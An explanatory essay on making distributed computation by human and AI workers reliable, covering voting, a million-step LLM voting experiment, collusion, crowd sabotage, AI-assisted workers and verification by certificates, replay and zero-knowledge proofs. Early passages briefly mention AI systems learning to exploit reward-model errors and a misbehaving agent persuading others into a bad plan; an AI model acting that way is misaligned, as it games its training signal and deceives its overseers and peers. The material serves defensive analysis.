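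Real deliberation is harder than this calculation suggests, partly because there may be many acceptable answers. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and the agents who pick good answers can't agree on which to support, voting cannot bring the failure rate below 1 per cent. In a series of decisions, three well-behaved agents may each have a different plan, and choosing one agent's first action commits the group to a plan that the other two may not know how to continue. Christiano says the agents must therefore agree on a shared plan, so that any of them can carry on if one fails. He also assumes that the agents have similar abilities, since a misbehaving agent much cleverer than the others could persuade them to accept a bad proposal.

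The method stops working when the input itself causes the failure. Ten people who read the same misleading argument may all be misled, and adding an eleventh would not help. Christiano treats such inputs as a separate problem, which he calls security amplification.

AI systems can also share weaknesses that no outsider planted. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) tested reward models, which score an AI system's answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. A system trained on these scores can learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes. Combining several reward models did not eliminate the problem, because they all had similar error patterns. The talk *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* presents a method that combines several AI models and can decline to answer. It tolerates an adversary who controls fewer than half of the models, but its guarantees depend on how much the good models'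 answers overlap. The speaker had no method for obtaining good models.

### A million steps with AI workers

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested the arithmetic of step-by-step voting with large language models (LLMs) as the workers. The task was the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, single models had gone wrong after at most a few hundred moves.

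Each worker made one move. It received the previous move, the current position of the disks and the same strategy as every other worker. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move of another disk. The worker returned its move and the new position, which became the next worker's input.

The coordinator kept requesting answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If a worker is right with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, the correct answer wins a race to a lead of *k* with probability

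1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

In the 1,000-step example, a lead of three makes the whole computation right 99.9 per cent of the time. It takes an average of only 3.06 answers per step, because the coordinator stops at three unless they disagree. Meyerson and colleagues showed that the necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, as the size of a majority does, and that the cost grows exponentially with the number of steps given to each worker.

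The experiment used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that erred on roughly one step in 1,000. A single pass would have contained about 1,000 errors. With voting, the system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. *Ingest*, a set of online notes on the experiment, puts the cost at about $3,500, or a third of a cent per move. More advanced reasoning models would have cost thousands of dollars more even without mistakes, because each answer was more expensive.

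The workers' errors were not fully independent. Before the main run, Meyerson and colleagues had the model answer 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice and found no step that was wrong both times. This was weak evidence of independence, because with one error in 1,000, independent workers would be expected to produce only about 0.01 such steps in the whole sample. In the full run, independent errors would have made the first two votes both wrong on at most one or two steps, but this happened on many more when the system accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (words or parts of words) were wrong about 10 per cent of the time. The coordinator therefore threw away long or badly formatted answers and asked again, which removed some of the shared errors.

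Move 10,241 needed 18 votes. The input listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and some workers read a list from the wrong end. They mistook disk 14 for the top disk on a peg where the top disk was disk 2, and illegally moved disk 13 there. The two wrong answers contained the same illegal move but gave different final positions, so the coordinator counted their votes separately. The correct answer won, but an auditor who compared the workers' reasoning could have settled the matter with fewer votes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes an AI auditor that compares reasoning by finding where the agents diverge and judging the evidence on each side.

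The experiment depended on knowing in advance how to break the task into steps. Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the definition of a step and the strategy, and they distinguish executing a strategy from the insight needed to find one. Cognizant's own account, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), describes the achievement as "flawless execution of a known plan". The researchers also knew the correct answer to every step, which is rare in tasks worth giving to a million workers, so they could measure the error rate beforehand and confirm the result afterwards.

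The voting rule also required answers to match exactly, so it would not suit open-ended work like Soylent's. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that voting among five attempts improved results by only 2 percentage points on one set of programming problems, where many different programs can be correct.

In a smaller experiment on multiplication, Meyerson and colleagues had AI workers split up the problems as well as solve them. Some workers suggested ways to split a problem in two, others voted on the suggestions, and the process repeated until the pieces were simple enough to solve. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95 per cent of those with two six-digit numbers. There are well-known ways to split up multiplication, and Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems have no workable decomposition, or have one that is impractical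 to find.

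## What happens when workers cheat, collude or hand the work to an AI?

Paying for a second answer is worthwhile only if the two workers make mistakes in different places. In the million-step experiment, AI workers sometimes made the same mistake by accident, but correct answers still outvoted the errors. Human workers' answers stop being independent if they copy each other or agree on answers beforehand. The same happens if several of them ask the same AI model, even if they don't mean to deceive anyone. Sabotage breaks a different assumption, that errors are random, because a saboteur chooses where to introduce them.

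### Copying in the Nautical Almanac

Maskelyne gave each month of the Nautical Almanac to two computers, who worked at home from the same written rules and posted their tables to him. He then sent both sets to the comparer. One wrong digit could put a ship 60 miles from where its navigator believed it to be. In 1770 the comparer, Malachy Hitchens, found that Joseph Keach and Reuben Robbins were copying from each other instead of calculating separately. Both men lived in London and went to the same coffee house. Maskelyne dismissed them and demanded payment for the extra work they had caused. From then on he tried to give each month to two people who lived far apart. Croarken tells the story in a talk published by the Computer Conservation Society.

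Hitchens caught them because their tables were too similar. Suppose two computers each fill in the same table of 1,000 entries and get 1 per cent of the entries wrong. If they work independently, they will disagree on about 20 entries, and the chance that they never disagree is about two in a billion. A comparison that finds no differences is therefore suspicious.

Copying a few entries is harder to notice. Two independent computers will both get the same entry wrong about once in 10,000 entries, and even then their wrong figures will usually differ. If one copies a tenth of the table from the other, about one entry in 1,000 will contain an error the comparer cannot detect. The comparer will still find about 18 disagreements in every 1,000 entries, which looks normal.

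Identical mistakes are better evidence of copying than identical correct answers. A long calculation can produce many different wrong figures, so two honest people rarely arrive at the same one. Identical mistakes are weaker evidence on yes-or-no questions, because each has only one wrong answer and honest workers will often share it.

Maskelyne had one computer calculate the Moon's position at noon each day and another, whom he called the "anti-computer", calculate it at midnight, so neither could copy the other's figures. The comparer merged the two lists and took differences between successive entries six times over, much as in de Prony's later method, instead of looking for matching answers. The Moon's position changes smoothly, so the final differences should be regular. An error of one unit in a single entry changes seven of the sixth differences, by up to 20 units. If one computer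 is wrong by the same amount every day, the merged list zigzags, and the sixth differences magnify the error 32 times.

If the rules that both computers followed contained a mistake, the merged list could still be smooth. The comparer therefore calculated some typical values independently, and each year Maskelyne compared the Almanac with similar French tables.

### Collusion on crowd platforms

A coordinator on a crowd platform usually cannot tell which workers know one another. *Tuning the Diversity of Open-Ended Responses from the Crowd* (2014) describes a scheme in which workers propose answers and vote for the best, and acknowledges that a group could propose an answer and then all vote for it. One suggested remedy is to assume a maximum size for such a group and recruit enough other workers to outvote it.

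A large pool of workers gives little protection against collusion if workers choose their own tasks, as they did on Mechanical Turk. Three people who want to control a panel of five can all take the same task. Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar, in *Information Extraction and Manipulation Threats in Crowd-Powered Systems* (2014), therefore suggest that the coordinator assign workers to tasks. The table shows how often colluders would form a majority if the coordinator picked each panel at random from a large pool.

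| Colluders in the pool | Majority on a panel of 5 | Majority on a panel of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.12% | 0.003% |
| 20% | 5.8% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 32% | 27% |

Random assignment works well against a small group of colluders, but a long computation gives them many chances. If 5 per cent of workers collude and each panel has five members, the colluders would control at least one step of a 1,000-step computation 69 per cent of the time. Panels of nine reduce this to about 3 per cent. The colluders cannot choose which step they will control, so they are less likely to succeed if only a few steps are worth corrupting.

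Workers who share notes can also defeat gold questions that the coordinator reuses. Suppose the coordinator has 200 gold questions and puts 20 of them, chosen at random, into every batch of 100. If ten workers share the questions they have seen with an eleventh, those will include about 65 per cent of the gold questions, so the eleventh worker can recognise about 13 of the 20 in the new batch. If this worker answers those correctly and guesses between two options on every other question, 16 or 17 of the gold answers will be right. The coordinator will estimate the worker's accuracy at above 80 per cent, and weighted voting will give substantial weight to the worker's guesses.

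Sending each ordinary question to several workers makes gold questions somewhat harder to spot, because a repeated question is then not necessarily a gold one. But gold questions still repeat far more often. The coordinator can replace them regularly, although someone must first work out the answers to the new ones. Lasecki and colleagues note that this can be difficult or impossible in real settings.

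### The Shredder Challenge

In 2011 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, offered a $50,000 prize for reconstructing five documents, shredded into roughly 10,000 pieces in total, and answering questions about their contents. A team at the University of California, San Diego, led by Manuel Cebrian, asked the public to do the work.

The team put images of the pieces on a virtual board, where almost anyone could sign up and move any piece anywhere without approval. It promised to share the prize with helpers and the people who recruited them. According to UC San Diego, more than 3,600 people volunteered. The team entered two weeks late but reached the top three of more than 9,000 teams within five days.

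Each move was a step whose input was the whole board as earlier volunteers had left it. This made it easy to help, because volunteers could build on each other's progress, but it also let one person undo the work of hundreds.

Ordinary mistakes did little harm. Volunteers sometimes separated two pieces that belonged together, and Cebrian and his collaborator Iyad Rahwan later used the log of moves to measure how long volunteers took to rejoin them. On the third puzzle, volunteers repaired 79 per cent of these mistakes within two minutes, 86 per cent within ten minutes and 94 per cent within an hour. They could see the board and made the repairs as they worked, without being sent by a coordinator.

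The sabotage began on the night of 20 November, during the fourth puzzle. Someone scattered the assembled pieces, then began piling pieces on top of one another when other volunteers started to repair the damage. Piling did more harm because volunteers had to separate the pieces before they could look for matches. According to Rahwan's *How Crowdsourcing Turned On Me* (Nautilus, 2014), 342 people had made 39,299 moves on the puzzle over more than 38 hours before the first attack. One person destroyed all this progress with 416 moves in about an hour.

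The team had logged every move, so it could restore the board to an earlier state (rollback). It took the site offline for 12 hours, restored a safe version and banned the saboteur's logins and internet addresses. The ban worked only briefly. A later attack disrupted the board for about two hours, and the team closed the site for another eight hours before restoring it again. When the team stopped volunteers from piling up pieces, the saboteur pushed pieces to the edge of the board, where they were harder to see.

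The team did not notice one small attack, so the volunteers had to repair the damage without a rollback. One saboteur had made 190 moves in 133 seconds and broken 88 correct links. Sixteen volunteers needed 628 moves and 199 seconds to restore 86 of them. The repair took about eight times as much working time as the attack. This is a single case, but a small attack is also the easiest kind to recover from. During a 54-minute pause in the largest attack, the volunteers tried to repair the board and failed.

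Cebrian and Rahwan concluded that the crowd could recover from its own errors but could not defend itself against a determined saboteur. Mistakes were scattered over the board, and most could be reversed quickly. The saboteur attacked the largest completed sections and changed methods whenever the volunteers found a response. High accuracy among ordinary workers, even when they repair nearly every mistake, is therefore not evidence that a system can survive sabotage.

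Rollback restored the positions of the pieces, but it didn't restore the volunteers' enthusiasm. Cebrian told UC San Diego that people "just panicked". Almost all of the earlier volunteers returned at least once after the attacks, but no new ones contributed, and the crowd took about ten times as long to recover from a setback. The team also introduced a reputation system that restricted newcomers. The project had been open, with thousands of volunteers, but for the fifth puzzle the system allowed only volunteers from among the 20 best performers to take part.

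The team finished sixth. UC San Diego credited it with completing four puzzles, but Nautilus shows the fourth only partly assembled. Cebrian said he was fully confident that his team could have won within a week without the sabotage. This can't be tested. The fourth puzzle was about twice as large as the third, and the new restrictions may themselves have slowed the work.

The saboteur later sent an anonymous email that described the attacks accurately and called crowdsourcing "basically cheating". The sender claimed to belong to a competing team and to have recruited helpers on the message board 4chan. The logs contain eight login names associated with the attacks, probably belonging to two people, and no confirmation that a crowd took part. The winning team, which combined custom software with human checking, denied involvement.

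Identifying the saboteurs from the log was harder than seeing the damage. During an attack, honest volunteers made many rapid moves to repair the board, so their activity looked much like the saboteurs'. Two of the saboteurs' logins had moved pieces at an ordinary pace, and the researchers identified them only because these logins shared internet addresses with other suspicious accounts. This method would have missed a large group of unrelated people who each did a little damage.

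### Paying workers to act against another task

The Shredder saboteur wanted to stop a rival, but an attacker can also pay people who have no interest in the outcome. Lasecki and colleagues tested how many workers would agree to help. They posted two tasks on Mechanical Turk under different requester names. The first task sent workers to the second, where they had to type the text in an image. The first task also asked some workers to bring back information from the second or enter a particular answer there. The researchers ran both tasks, so the workers harmed nobody. Each task paid five cents, and 1,140 people took part, with at least 140 in each version.

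In the baseline version, workers only had to complete the second task and return to click a button, and 73.8 per cent did so. When the researchers asked for the text from an obviously fake credit card, 62.1 per cent returned with it, which was not a statistically significant difference from the baseline. When the card looked real, the share fell to 32.8 per cent.

About a quarter of the workers failed to return even when the request was harmless, so we can't conclude that two-thirds refused on principle to copy the realistic card. Still, the realistic card reduced the return rate by more than half, so many workers seem to have noticed what the request might mean. The experiment did not establish why workers didn't return.

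Another version tested whether workers would enter false answers. Some saw an ambiguous handwritten word, actually "fun", with an instruction to type "sun". They completed this task as readily as the baseline task. The most common answer was "gun" without the instruction and "sun" with it, so a coordinator who accepted the most common answer would have recorded the attacker's word.

Workers resisted more when the instruction was plainly false. When the researchers showed other workers the clearly written word "length" and again told them to type "sun", significantly fewer completed the task. Of those who did, 28 per cent typed "sun" and the rest typed the correct word. If each of five panel members had a 28 per cent chance of obeying, the false word would win a majority about 14 per cent of the time, even though the attacker had recruited the whole panel. Clear questions therefore protect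 a vote better than ambiguous ones, because workers can see that the suggested answer is wrong.

Higher pay weakens this protection. Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar (2015), in *The Cost of Asking Crowd Workers to Behave Maliciously*, again found that roughly one-third of workers would hand over potentially sensitive information from another task, and that raising the payment could double that number. They treat the cost of recruiting workers as something a coordinator can use to design a defence. For example, an attacker may not find it worthwhile to pay a majority of workers to mislabel a photograph, but a credit card number may be worth far more than the few cents needed to hire the worker who sees it.

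Giving the same task to several workers can make theft easier. If one worker in 100 would misuse a card number, showing it to one worker carries a 1 per cent risk, and showing it to 11 carries a risk of about 10 per cent. A coordinator can show each worker only part of the number, but several workers can put the parts together, so the coordinator has to consider what a group could learn as well as what each worker sees.

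Checking can also be vulnerable. In many systems, a few people change a text or an answer and a few others approve the change before the next group continues. Lasecki and colleagues point out that a small group that controls one contribution and its check can undo the progress of a much larger group. A log of earlier versions, like Wikipedia's, allows recovery, but the researchers knew of few comparable systems on Mechanical Turk that kept one for this purpose.

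Some workers helped by reporting the suspicious task to the researchers. A coordinator could make such reports easier and reward them. It could also release sensitive work to a few trusted workers first and wait for their response before opening it to everyone, so that they could raise an alarm before an attacker recruited a large group.

### Workers who use AI

In 2014 Lasecki and colleagues considered automated accounts relatively easy to detect, because most crowd tasks required human understanding. Language models have removed much of that protection. A worker can paste a question into a model and submit its reply without reading either. The record will contain a plausible answer from a single account, with no sign that a model wrote it.

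*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes a five-minute survey run on two platforms. The researchers recruited 50 people through Prolific and 49 through Mechanical Turk, all based in the United States with approval rates above 98 per cent. Their detection rules flagged 8 per cent of the Prolific participants and 83.7 per cent of those from Mechanical Turk as AI users.

The samples were small, and the rules may have missed some AI users or flagged some honest people. Accounting for sampling error alone, the true flagging rate could be roughly 3 to 19 per cent on Prolific and 71 to 91 per cent on Mechanical Turk. The difference between the platforms is too large to be due to chance. Every participant had passed the same approval-rate threshold, so the difference also shows that an approval rate guarantees little.

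On Mechanical Turk, 40.8 per cent of participants had internet addresses that matched another participant's in the first three of the four numbers. None of the Prolific participants did. *A Penny for Your Prompts* suggests that this may indicate coordination. People can also share a network for innocent reasons, but a coordinator can't assume that 49 accounts supplied 49 independent answers.

Mechanical Turk's closure does not remove the problem, because the rules also flagged some participants on Prolific, a platform many academic researchers had already switched to. Researchers have also begun to ask one another how they deal with AI use. The questionnaire in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) covers signs of AI use, the reliability of detection tools, when researchers consider AI use acceptable, and whether respondents used AI to fill in the questionnaire.

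Whether AI use is acceptable depends on the task's purpose. If a coordinator needs correct photograph labels, an accurate AI may label them better than a tired person. If the coordinator wants to know what people think, an AI reply is useless even if it sounds reasonable. In both cases, a coordinator who pays several people for separate judgements may receive the same AI's judgement several times.

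Gold questions offer limited protection against workers who use an AI, because a good model will answer many of them correctly. A worker who pastes in every question may even look unusually reliable. Attention checks, which researchers include in surveys to find out whether respondents are reading the questions, have the same weakness. An AI can pass these checks even if the person never reads them.

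### Why ten answers from one model are not ten opinions

Suppose an AI model is right about 90 per cent of the time. It gives the same wrong answer every time to 9 per cent of questions, and makes random errors about 1 per cent of the time on the rest. If ten workers all use this model, taking the majority answer will remove almost all of the random errors but none of the repeated ones. The majority will be wrong on about 9 per cent of questions, compared with about 10 per cent for a single answer.

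Ten independent workers who are each right 90 per cent of the time would do far better. Their majority would be wrong only about once in 1,100 questions, with ties settled by a coin toss. The individual answers are about equally accurate in both cases, but when the workers aren't independent, a mistake by one means that the others have probably made it too.

Statisticians measure this with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 when the workers' errors are unrelated and 1 when they always go wrong together. If *n* answers are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation, their average is as informative as the average of

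*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent answers. The correlation in the example is about 0.9, so ten answers are worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.9), or about 1.1. Buying more doesn't solve the problem, because the value can never rise above 1/ρ. Even with a correlation of only 0.5, a thousand answers are worth fewer than two independent ones.

A few AI users can noticeably weaken a human panel. The table below uses panels of nine. The people who answer for themselves each have a 90 per cent chance of getting any question right, and their errors are independent. The others use the model described above.

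| Panel members who use the same model | Majority wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09% |
| 2 | 0.25% |
| 3 | 1.0% |
| 4 | 3.7% |
| 5 or more | 9% |

When three of nine workers use the same AI model, a wrong majority becomes about 11 times as likely. If the model misunderstands a question, all three give the same wrong answer, and only two of the other six need to make a mistake for the majority to be wrong. If five workers use the model, the other four cannot outvote its errors.

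If 8 per cent of workers used AI, as the Prolific result suggests, about 3 per cent of randomly chosen panels of nine would contain at least three AI users. At the Mechanical Turk rate, more than 99 per cent would contain at least five. These figures assume the worst case, in which every AI user chose the same model. But different models may still share errors, as the reward models in the earlier experiments did.

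The coordinator may mistake this agreement for reliability, as in the earlier example where one weak worker copied another. Gold questions can expose the shared errors only if the coordinator includes questions that the model gets wrong and checks whether workers made the same mistakes.

### Which defence fits which failure

Each defence works against particular kinds of failure and leaves others untouched.

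| Failure | Defence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One person uses several accounts | Identity checks | A real person can still copy or use AI |
| Careless or disruptive newcomers | Reputation and restricted access | Honest newcomers lose access, and trusted workers may cheat |
| A group tries to control a vote | Random assignment | A large group will still win some panels |
| Sabotage of shared work | Logs and rollback | Lost time and confidence do not return |
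| AI use or unusual activity | Behavioural traces | Honest people can look suspicious |

Identity checks would have made it harder for the Shredder saboteurs to return under new names, but they would not have prevented Keach and Robbins from copying, since Maskelyne already knew who both men were. Separating the workers was a better response to copying. On a modern platform, however, workers in different countries may still be in the same online group or use the same AI model.

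Rollback is also harder when later steps have used a bad answer. On the Shredder board, the team could return every piece to its earlier position. In a branching computation, the coordinator must use the audit trail to find and rerun every step that depended on the bad answer. Restoring the record will not undo actions that people have already taken because of the final result, such as publishing a table or sending money.

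Behavioural traces include how quickly a worker answers, whether they type or paste the reply, and which other accounts share their internet address. These can show that an answer arrived in an unusual way, but they rarely prove why. Suppose 80 of 1,000 workers use AI. A detector that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others will flag 72 AI users and 46 honest workers, so about two in five of the flagged workers did the work themselves. They will lose their pay if the coordinator withholds it from everyone flagged.

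## Can a result be checked without trusting the workers or the coordinator?

Identity checks and behavioural traces help a coordinator decide which workers to trust. An auditor who can test the result itself doesn't need to know who produced it, or whether the coordinator was honest. Makers of mathematical tables could often test their results, because neighbouring numbers in a table are related.

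### Checking a table by its differences

Suppose a table of squares reads 1, 4, 9, 16, 26, 36, 49. Its second differences, the differences between successive gaps, are 2, 2, 3, 0, 3, when they should all be 2. One entry that is too large by 1 makes the gap before it too large by 1 and the gap after it too small by 1, so it changes three second differences by +1, −2 and +1. The middle one comes from 16, 26 and 36, so the error is in the fifth entry, which should be 25.

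The pattern can also show how the error arose, and whether it carried on down the sheet as mistakes could in de Prony's office.

| What went wrong | Table | Second differences |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, 36, 49 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Someone miscopied one entry | 1, 4, 9, 16, 26, 36, 49 | 2, 2, 3, 0, 3 |
| A worker added 16 and 9 wrongly and carried on | 1, 4, 9, 16, 26, 37, 50 | 2, 2, 3, 1, 2 |
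| A worker wrote a gap of 10 instead of 9 and carried on | 1, 4, 9, 16, 26, 38, 52 | 2, 2, 3, 2, 2 |
| The starting value was wrong | 2, 5, 10, 17, 26, 37, 50 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |

Every entry in the last row is wrong, but the second differences are all correct. An error that is the same in every entry, or grows by the same amount from one entry to the next, leaves the second differences unchanged. The auditor can rule out such errors by working out two entries independently, for example the first and the last. If both are right and every second difference is 2, the whole table is right. This check works no matter who filled in the table, and for 1,000 squares it takes two multiplications and about 2,000 subtractions.

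The check is less complete for logarithms because their entries are rounded. Rounding can change each entry by up to half a unit in its last decimal place. This can change a second difference by up to two units, which is enough to hide a small mistake. The method also needs numbers that change smoothly, so it does not work on data such as a list of occupation codes from a census.

### The Equational Theories Project

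Some results that don't form a smooth table can still come with a certificate. The Equational Theories Project, which began online in September 2024, used certificates to combine the work of more than fifty people, many of whom didn't know one another.

The project studied magmas. A magma is a collection of objects with an operation, written ◇, that turns two of them into one. Some magmas obey the commutative law, *x* ◇ *y* = *y* ◇ *x*, and some obey the associative law, *x* ◇ (*y* ◇ *z*) = (*x* ◇ *y*) ◇ *z*. There are 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times. The project aimed to determine, for every pair of laws, whether a magma that obeys the first must also obey the second. That makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the project had answered them all by 14 April 2025.

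A counterexample is a certificate for the answer "no". For instance, rock, paper, scissors shows that the commutative law does not imply the associative law. Let *x* ◇ *y* be the winner when *x* plays *y*, with a draw returning the same object. The order of the players doesn't matter, so the commutative law holds. But (rock ◇ paper) ◇ scissors is scissors, while rock ◇ (paper ◇ scissors) is rock. A reader can check this in a minute without knowing who thought of it.

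Finding counterexamples took much more work than checking them. One search went through about 4.3 billion small magmas and used 165 hours of processor time. It produced 524 magmas, none with more than four objects, that together settled about 13.6 million of the 13.9 million questions whose answer is "no". The hardest remaining question took several months, and its proof is more than 4,000 lines long. When the answer is "yes", the certificate is a series of substitutions that turns one side of the second law into the other. Programs called automated theorem provers found most of these series.

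Organisers posted tasks on GitHub, a site for sharing code. A contributor claimed a task by commenting on it, and a script ensured that only one person held each task at a time. When the contributor submitted a proof, other scripts checked it and a maintainer reviewed it before adding it to the collection. People could work on a few questions with one technique and ignore everything else. Earlier collaborative projects in mathematics, known as Polymath projects, had relied on human moderators to review and combine contributions, which would not have been practical for 22 million questions.

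The check could be automatic because contributors wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every inference. A small program called the kernel does this, and it applies the same test whether a proof comes from a professor, an amateur or an AI model. This mattered because many of the contributors' informal proofs had serious errors. A wrong proof fails the test, so the question stays open and no wrong answer enters the record. The project also asked about finite magmas, and one of those questions, together with its mirror image, is still open because nobody has proved or disproved it.

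### What Lean did not check

Lean checks a proof against a formal statement, but people must check that the statement means what they intend. If someone had mistyped the commutative law as *x* ◇ *y* = *x* ◇ *y*, Lean would have correctly accepted a proof that every other law implies it. Maintainers therefore reviewed the definitions by hand.

The checker is also software. Bugs that let a false statement through the kernel are rare, but some have been found, and Lean allows users to add some material unchecked to save time. The project guarded against these problems by rerunning all the proofs through the kernel and by using a second checker, lean4lean. It also banned commands that rely on Lean's compiler, which is much larger than the kernel.

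Lean did not check how the answers were combined. The project formalised 10,657 proofs of "yes" and 586,925 of "no", or about 2.7 per cent of the total. Ordinary programs outside Lean worked out the rest from these. They used the rules that if law A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C, and that if A implies B but not C, then B does not imply C. They also used the rule that reversing the order of the operation in both laws leaves the answer unchanged.

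Lean validated most of the 22 million answers only indirectly, although Bolan and colleagues describe all of them as validated by Lean. A bug in the outside programs could put a wrong answer in the final list even if every formal proof were correct. An auditor could guard against this by writing a separate program to derive the list again. Bolan and colleagues note that the whole list could in principle be proved in Lean as a single theorem.

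The same approach has worked on at least one other large problem. In the Busy Beaver Challenge, volunteers used several programming languages to analyse about 180 million simple computing machines, and Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean, checked the final proof. Both projects dealt with questions that people could state exactly. Proof checkers can't verify answers to questions that people can't state this way, such as whether a photograph shows a cat.

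### Replaying the audit trail

An auditor can check what the coordinator did with human answers even when those answers have no certificates. TurKit, a tool that lets a program ask Mechanical Turk workers questions, makes this fairly easy because it stores every answer.

Its original purpose was to save time and money. Little (2011), in *Programming with Human Computation*, describes a program that waits an hour for a worker's answer and then crashes on the next line because of a typing error. Without a stored answer, the programmer would have to pay for the question again and wait another hour. TurKit avoids this as follows:

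1. The program always starts from its first line.
2. When it reaches a question for a worker, TurKit looks for a stored answer and uses it if there is one.
3. If there is no answer yet, TurKit posts the question, unless it has already done so, and stops the program.
4. TurKit runs the program again later, and it gets a little further each time.

TurKit matches answers to questions by their order, so the program has to do the same things in the same order on every run. Its random choices must also repeat, so TurKit stores the number it generates them from. In Little's example, a program collects five ideas for things to see in New York and then asks workers to compare them. If the programmer changes five to ten after the comparisons have begun, the program will treat the answer to the first comparison as the sixth idea. TurKit catches some of these mismatches but not all.

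Anyone who has the program and the database can replay the whole computation without asking any workers. They can also add lines that print intermediate results. The largest of 20 programs that Little measured had posted 956 tasks, and replaying it took 10.6 seconds. He published most of his own experiments in a form that can be replayed this way.

A successful replay proves that this program produces this result from these stored answers. It would expose a coordinator who miscounted votes or used a different rule from the published one. It does not prove that people gave the answers, or that the answers were right. If all five workers misread a question, the replay will reproduce their mistake.

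A replay also doesn't prove that the stored answers are the ones the workers sent. The database is a text file, and Little sometimes edited it by hand so that he could rerun the second half of an experiment without repeating the first. This was harmless, but a dishonest coordinator could change votes in the same way, and the replay would still run perfectly. A coordinator could also clear the database, run the program several times with new workers and publish only the run with the most convenient result. An auditor who suspects this can run the program again with new workers, but that costs as much as the original, and honest workers may give different answers.

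### Proving that the answers were combined correctly

One way to stop a coordinator from changing answers is to have each worker publish a commitment, a short code that the worker's computer calculates from the answers and a random number. The code doesn't reveal the answers, and the worker can't later claim that it was made from different ones. If the coordinator later publishes all the answers, anyone can check them against the commitments and repeat the computation.

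Sometimes the answers have to stay private, for example because they contain medical judgements. *Evaluate and Guard the Wisdom of Crowds* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses a zero-knowledge proof for this case, which convinces a reader that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The workers publish commitments to their answers and send the answers to the coordinator. The coordinator combines the answers, commits to the results and rates each worker. It then proves that it knows a set of answers that match every commitment and lead to exactly these results and ratings. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a coordinator who had changed an answer or favoured a worker in the ratings could not produce such a proof.

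The client can use a single proof to check that the results are genuine without seeing the individual answers, and a worker can use the same proof to check the rating that determines their pay without seeing anyone else's work.

To make the proof, the coordinator has to turn its method into a long list of additions and multiplications. Liu and colleagues did this for majority voting and for two methods that give more weight to better workers. In one of these, CRH, a worker's weight is the logarithm of the ratio of all workers' errors to that worker's own errors. A worker who makes a tenth of all the errors therefore counts about 3.3 times as much as one who makes half of them. Like the Dawid–Skene method, CRH measures errors against its own estimate of the answers and normally repeats the calculation several times. Each round needs its own proof.

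The next table shows the computing resources needed for 30 workers who each answered 100 yes-or-no questions. Groth16 and Spartan are two existing systems for producing such proofs, and ZC is the other weighted method.

| Method | Groth16: time to make proof | Groth16: time to check it | Spartan: time to make proof | Spartan: time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 4.0 seconds | 0.001 seconds | 2.0 seconds | 0.36 seconds |
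| CRH | 44.9 seconds | 0.001 seconds | 24 seconds | 2.31 seconds |
| ZC | 68.3 seconds | 0.001 seconds | 32 seconds | 2.4 seconds |

These costs are small compared with paying people for 3,000 answers. For the majority vote, about four-fifths of the work is checking the commitments, and the rest is counting the votes. But if the answers aren't private, it is simpler to publish them, because an ordinary computer could count the votes almost instantly.

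The proof shows that the coordinator followed the method, but the method can still give wrong results. On a real set of 108 questions answered by 39 people, both weighted methods were right 78.4 per cent of the time and majority voting 75.9 per cent. The coordinator could have supplied a valid proof for all of these results, including the wrong ones.

A dishonest coordinator could also open fake accounts and commit to false answers under their names, and those answers would count in the proof like any other worker's. Or it could refuse to register an honest worker's commitment. The worker would notice, but an outsider would have to decide whom to believe. Someone other than the coordinator therefore needs to keep the list of workers and commitments.

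### Directing work without seeing the data

Zero-knowledge proofs protect against an untrusted coordinator. *Supervised Distributed Computing* (Augustine, Scheideler and Werthmann, 2025) covers the opposite case, in which the coordinator is honest but cannot redo the work, and many workers are dishonest. This coordinator, called the supervisor, knows which steps depend on which but never handles the data. Workers pass their answers directly to one another, and each worker checks the answers it receives before using them.

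The simplest case is a chain of steps. The supervisor picks a random worker for the first step. When that worker reports that the step is done, the supervisor picks another for the second step and puts the two in touch. If the second worker rejects the first one's answer, either could be lying. The supervisor then goes back one step and picks a new worker for it, without trying to find out which one lied.

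Each bad worker can therefore waste at most about two rounds (a round is the time one step takes). If one worker in twelve is bad, a chain of 1,000 steps takes about 1,200 rounds. Giving the whole chain to one worker would be riskier, because a bad worker could behave well until the last step and then force the supervisor to start over.

Checking a step has to take much less work than doing it. Augustine and colleagues give working schemes for sorting and for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers). Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. To check a claimed product, a worker can multiply the second matrix by a random column of zeros and ones, multiply the first matrix by the result, and see whether this equals the claimed product times the same column. This takes about three million multiplications. A wrong product passes at most half the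 time, so the chance that it passes 20 such checks is less than one in a million. The supervisor also keeps short codes calculated from the data, which workers can use to check that they received the right input.

The original scheme works only if bad workers are rare. The proof for a chain of steps allows up to one in twelve workers to be bad, and if a step can take answers from two earlier steps, the limit falls below 1 per cent. In *Supervised Distributed Computing*, Augustine, Hillebrandt and colleagues (2026) presented a version that works with any fixed share of bad workers below 100 per cent.

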